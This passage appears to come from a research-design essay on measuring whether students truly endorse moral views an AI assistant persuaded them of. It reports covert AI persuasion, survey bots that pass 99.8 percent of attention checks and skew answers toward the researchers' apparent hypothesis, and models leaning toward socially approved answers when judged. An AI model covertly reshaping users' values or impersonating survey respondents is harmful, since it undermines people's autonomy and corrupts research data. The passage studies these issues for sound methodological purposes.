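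That makes about 4,700 students. Putting more of them on the long list and fewer on the public question would reduce the total to about 4,400. But detecting a 5-point gap would take four times as many, and the average gap was under 10 points in most subjects studied so far. Testing whether the assistant had created the gap would also require a list experiment among students who had talked about travel. Comparing two such gaps doubles the variance, so each of the six groups would need about 3,140 students, or 18,800 in all.

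Comparing secret ballots with public answers takes far fewer students than the list does, about 390 in each group to detect the same 10-point gap. The list is worth using only if students don't trust the ballot.

Suppose the assistant raises private agreement by 15 points. To detect whether disclosing its influence removes half that gain, the researchers would need about 700 students who are told about the influence and 700 who are not. With 1,100 more in the travel group, the whole design needs about 7,200 students, or 2,900 without the list.

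### What would count for and against endorsement

The table shows four invented sets of results. In each, 40 percent of the students who talked about travel agree with the statement, both in public and in private. The other percentages are for students who talked about meat.

| Result | Agree in public | Agree in private | Agree in private after disclosure | Would pay for the whole table to have chicken |
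|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed but not held | 60% | 42% | 42% | Many |
| Held until the source came out | 56% | 55% | 42% | Few |
| Held or followed, but unwanted as a shared rule | 56% | 55% | 54% | Many |
| Endorsed under these conditions | 56% | 55% | 54% | Few |

The case for endorsement would be stronger if the students also applied the view to caged hens, gave up $2 for the bean dish more often than the travel group, and still agreed with the view two months later. If they agreed on the ballot but chose the chicken as often as everyone else, the evidence would be mixed, since people sometimes act against values they hold.

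Researchers could easily mistake a failure to detect a drop in agreement for endorsement. With 700 students in each half, the margin of error for the effect of disclosure is about 5 points, so even if measured agreement did not fall, disclosure could have undone up to a third of the 15-point gain. Researchers should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, and claim endorsement only if the confidence interval excludes a loss that large.

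Total agreement could also stay the same if as many students adopt the view after disclosure as drop it. The researchers would be able to use the codes on the ballots to link each student's two votes without learning any names.

### When the source discredits a good view

A student who drops the view after disclosure may have been right to hold it. The argument that animals suffer on factory farms is just as strong if a company asked an assistant to make it. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that many outside influences can change people's views without undermining their autonomy, and it discusses conversations with AI alongside conversations with other people. If disclosure merely triggers distrust of machines, researchers would mistake that distrust for a lack of endorsement.

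Researchers can measure the distrust separately. With another group, the assistant could argue for something students have plenty of other reasons to believe, such as that it is wrong to punish people for accidents they could not have prevented. If disclosure lowers agreement with this statement just as much, researchers can learn little from the effect of disclosure about students' views on factory farming. A further group could read the same arguments in an essay by a person and then learn that the researchers had paid for it. If students reject the essay's arguments as readily as the assistant's, they object to hidden persuasion in general rather than to AI.

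After the disclosure, it would also help to give students time to reread their conversation and the best case for the other side before voting. Someone who sees that the assistant left out an important fact has a better reason to change her mind than someone who just dislikes being persuaded by software.

The test could also err in the opposite direction, because students who have just voted for a view may defend it out of pride, whatever they learn about its source. Some students should therefore hear about the assistant's instructions before they first vote.

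Even with these precautions, if students stopped agreeing with a view after disclosure, that would show only that their support had depended on their not knowing something, not that the view is false or worthless. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators wholly dismiss preferences that people have adapted to their circumstances.

### Values that leave no gap

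Private answers and lists cannot detect students who have internalized the assistant's view, like the Princeton men who grew comfortable with drinking, but the comparison with the travel group can. If 55 percent of one group privately agree and 40 percent of the other do, the assistant caused the difference, even if the students are sincere. The comparison does not show whether the students hold the view in a way that leaves them free to reconsider it.

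Some philosophers think this freedom is what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes accounts on which people govern themselves only if they can evaluate their motives and adjust them in response. On these accounts, people whose education left them unable to question their attitudes would be under the control of whoever educated them.

Researchers could test this by giving students new facts, some relevant to their view and some not. Someone who opposes factory farming because animals suffer should object less to a farm where the animals live outdoors, but the color of the barns should make no difference to her. If students the assistant has persuaded respond to such facts as much as other people who hold the view do, they probably hold it in much the same way.

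The comparison would be imprecise, because most supporters in the meat group would have agreed anyway. The assistant would have persuaded only about 15 of every 55, assuming it dissuaded nobody. Suppose that 60 percent of supporters who would have agreed anyway soften their judgment of the outdoor farm, but only 30 percent of the persuaded do. The figure for all 55 would then be about 52 percent, only 8 points lower than for supporters in the travel group.

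### Reflecting with borrowed standards

Students who learn everything about the assistant, think it over for a week and still agree may have judged the matter by standards that came from the same assistant. If years of conversation have taught them to give animal suffering a lot of weight and tradition almost none, their approval of the result is unsurprising.

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (2010 online edition), he asks why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of justice when the process that limits their options can also shape those wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he could not have them, yet if we judge by his wants, keeping them from him seems to do him no harm.

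Elster thought adaptive preferences, such as the fox's distaste for grapes he cannot reach, undermine autonomy, unlike those of people who deliberately adjust their aims to what they can achieve. Colburn attributes the difference to covert influence, meaning that the preference has an explanation the person could not know and still keep the preference. The fox could hardly go on calling the grapes sour while admitting that he says so only because they are out of reach. This supports the disclosure test, in which a student is told exactly how the assistant changed her mind. If she still agrees, the influence does not need to stay hidden to work.

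The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains Harry Frankfurt's view that people act autonomously when they wholeheartedly identify with the desire that moves them. A smoker may lack this identification if he wants a cigarette but also wants not to be moved by that desire. By Frankfurt's standard, a student endorses the view about meat if she wants to be someone who acts on it.

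But her past also shaped her opinion of her own desires. The same entry reports the objection that under manipulation or oppression, people's reflective judgments may be "just as tainted" as their ordinary ones. Colburn recounts Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she wants to be rid of this reluctance because it is disobedient. Frankfurt's approach seems to favor the wish to obey, although the reluctance looks more like her own. Also, if each judgment needs approval from a higher one, the series of approvals never ends.

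According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first answered that a decisive commitment can end the regress, and later that being satisfied with one's motives, without restlessness or resistance, is enough. The later answer stops the regress but does little for the problem of AI influence, because a very successful persuader would leave people perfectly satisfied.

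John Christman looked to the history of the desire instead. Mele (1993) quotes his three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. The first is that the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. The second is that nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance. The third is that the reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. Disclosure approximates the first condition by drawing a student's attention to how her view developed, but only afterward, when the view may already affect how she judges the process.

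Researchers could improve on this by asking people who have not been through the process. Students in the travel group could read other students' conversations about meat and say whether they would be content to have their own minds changed that way. AI may have influenced their standards too, but not through these conversations.

Adding a second assistant, which argues that eating factory-farmed meat is acceptable, would make the test more direct. Suppose that after the conversations, 55 percent of one group and 25 percent of the other agree with the statement. Both groups then learn about the persuasion, read each other's best arguments and vote again. If agreement moves to 42 and 38 percent, reflection has reversed most of the assistants' effect. If it stays at 55 and 25 percent and each group says it stands by its view, their endorsement mostly depends on which assistant they talked to.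 Experiments on persuasion by people could also produce this second result, so it would be a reason to doubt how much reflective approval proves, whether the persuader is a person or an AI.

This test cannot detect the influence of values that the two assistants share. If both treat individual choice as more important than family duty, students in both groups may absorb that assumption, and comparing the groups will not reveal it.

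Recent writing on AI and preference change puts less weight on whether people approve of their values at a single moment. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) asks whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise their aims, and have a say in governing the systems that shape their choices. Outsiders can check some of these conditions without relying on the person's own judgment, such as whether a student could have switched the assistant off or found the opposing arguments. But choosing these conditions is itself a value judgment, and people who would rather defer to a trusted authority may reject them.

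Sharma and colleagues treat a judgment as authentic if it fits the person's deeper guiding principles. In their example, someone cares about a forest, but an assistant unconsciously pressures them into putting economic needs first. Researchers could compare a student's new view with principles she stated a year earlier, but this comparison would also count against a student who had found good reason to revise her principles.

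Kanwal and Tran add that the questions researchers ask partly create people's preferences. People judge a medical treatment more favorably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the odds are the same. A student who had never thought about factory farms might form a view while filling in the ballot. To measure how much the study itself shapes students' views, the researchers could ask some students nothing between the conversation and the two-month survey.

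These tests don't prove that anyone's standards are independent of AI, but everyone's standards are also shaped by parents, teachers and friends. According to some accounts described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it doesn't matter where a person's higher-order attitudes came from. For those who think it does, the realistic aim is to find out whether people still hold a view after learning its source, hearing the other side, and learning what people with different influences concluded.

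### Losing the comparison group

Most of the students who talk about travel for ten minutes have probably already used AI for years. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. The experiment therefore measures the effect of one more conversation, not AI's overall influence on the students' values. If earlier conversations had already persuaded most of them, the extra one might have no effect, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that AI has little influence.

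Even people who never use AI may pick up its habits from those who do. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) cite research by Yakura and colleagues which found that people have become more likely to use words that language models favor, such as "delve." Moral views might spread the same way.

Researchers could pay some people to stop using AI for a few months, as in the experiments that paid people to leave social media. This would measure the effect of recent use, though it could not remove what people had already absorbed. To include influence between friends, researchers could assign entire student residences to use an assistant or go without. But students who live together tend to think alike, so each one adds less information. If each residence has 50 students and answers within a residence have a correlation of 0.02, the required sample roughly doubles, because 1 + 49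 × 0.02 ≈ 2.

Researchers could compare people's views today with surveys from before ChatGPT's release in 2022, but much else has changed since then. Perhaps the best option is to record people's private views on a new moral issue now, while they are still making up their minds and assistants have had little chance to influence them, and then follow the same people as assistants begin to discuss it.

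### When AI answers the survey

AI-written answers are a particular concern in a study of AI-shaped values. If a student uses an assistant to answer whether she endorses a view she got from an assistant, the answer may reflect the assistant's values instead of hers.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes online surveys by itself. It gives each fictitious respondent an age, income and party, remembers earlier answers, and types with plausible mistakes. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, the program passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks. Completing a survey cost about 5 cents, while a typical survey pays $1.50.

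The program's answers could also lean toward what researchers seemed to hope to find. In a simulated version of an experiment on attacking other countries, 57 percent of its fictitious respondents supported striking a non-democracy and 23 percent supported striking a democracy, a difference of 34 percentage points, compared with about 9 in a replication with people.

Such answers could create or hide a gap between public and private views. If *c* is the share of answers that come from AI, the researchers observe

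observed gap = (1 − *c*) × people's gap + *c* × AI's gap

Suppose that AI programs produce 16 percent of a study's answers. If people have no gap but the programs infer the hypothesis and produce a gap of 40 points, the study will find a gap of 6.4 points. If people have a gap of 10 points and the programs show none, the study will find a gap of 8.4 points. The programs might well show none, because Westwood's programs did not endorse two socially undesirable statements even on an anonymous scale.

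Researchers dispute how often this happens in real surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who get help from AI, programs that complete a survey after someone gives them a link, and programs that maintain accounts with survey companies on their own. They argue that Westwood showed only that a program can complete a survey. One of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it.

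Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that Prolific funded. The study's detection tool flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 percent of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The flagged responses were so poor that they probably came from older, simpler programs. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot verify the result because Prolific has not released the tool.

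Getting help from AI seems more common. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin recorded how 250 people typed and pasted during a survey about drones. They suspected that under 10 percent of people on Prolific and over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk had AI help with at least one written answer, but they could not confirm this. Asking people not to use AI seemed to work on Prolific, while blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers.

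AI-assisted survey responses are also getting harder to detect. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance when a program imitated a whole respondent. Records of how respondents behaved during the survey helped identify such programs.

The simplest way to keep AI out of the responses is to avoid the internet. Westwood recommends student samples and face-to-face interviews, among other options, and the proposed study uses paper ballots in a supervised room. An interviewer would also keep AI out but could make students less candid, so the supervisor should check who enters and never see the ballots. The two-month survey would have to take place on campus too.

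### Simulated respondents

Some researchers use language models in place of human participants. This would make the proposed study much cheaper, since thousands of simulated students could complete the list experiment in an afternoon. *Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies list experiments to AI models, notes that the usual need for large samples is hardly a constraint with models. But a large sample of a model's answers precisely estimates how the model answers, which may differ from how people do.

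Simulating respondents with language models is especially unsuitable for measuring private rejection of a norm. The models learn largely from public text, where people who hide their views have left little trace of them. Some text is anonymous and candid, but researchers cannot assume that a model weighs it correctly. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reports that simulated answers differ most from people's on socially sensitive questions. It also cites evidence that models favor socially approved answers, especially when the context suggests that someone is judging them.

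*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) simulated pluralistic ignorance in 100 scenarios, each with 20 AI agents, 16 of which had instructions to oppose a norm privately. In group discussions, 64 to 94 percent of these dissenters went along with the norm, depending on the model. When one participant openly objected, the others seldom followed, though with GPT-4o they did in 48 percent of scenarios.

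YS wrote the private views into the instructions, so the experiment could not measure what anyone privately thinks. YS also told dissenters in the instructions that they wanted to fit in, and counted neutral remarks as conformity. Without the pressure to conform in the instructions, conformity rates were still 52 to 92 percent. The results also differed between models, so a researcher could get a fragile norm or an unshakable one by choosing a different model.

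Simulations do not reliably reproduce ordinary experiments either. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) had 10 models repeat 12 well-established studies. They found that agreement with the human results was limited and inconsistent, and that larger models were not reliably better.

Researchers could still use simulated students to find confusing questions or check that their analysis works before recruiting anyone. Before trusting a simulation's estimate of private views, they would have to compare it with secret ballots from real people on the same subject, and repeat the comparison as those people's views changed.
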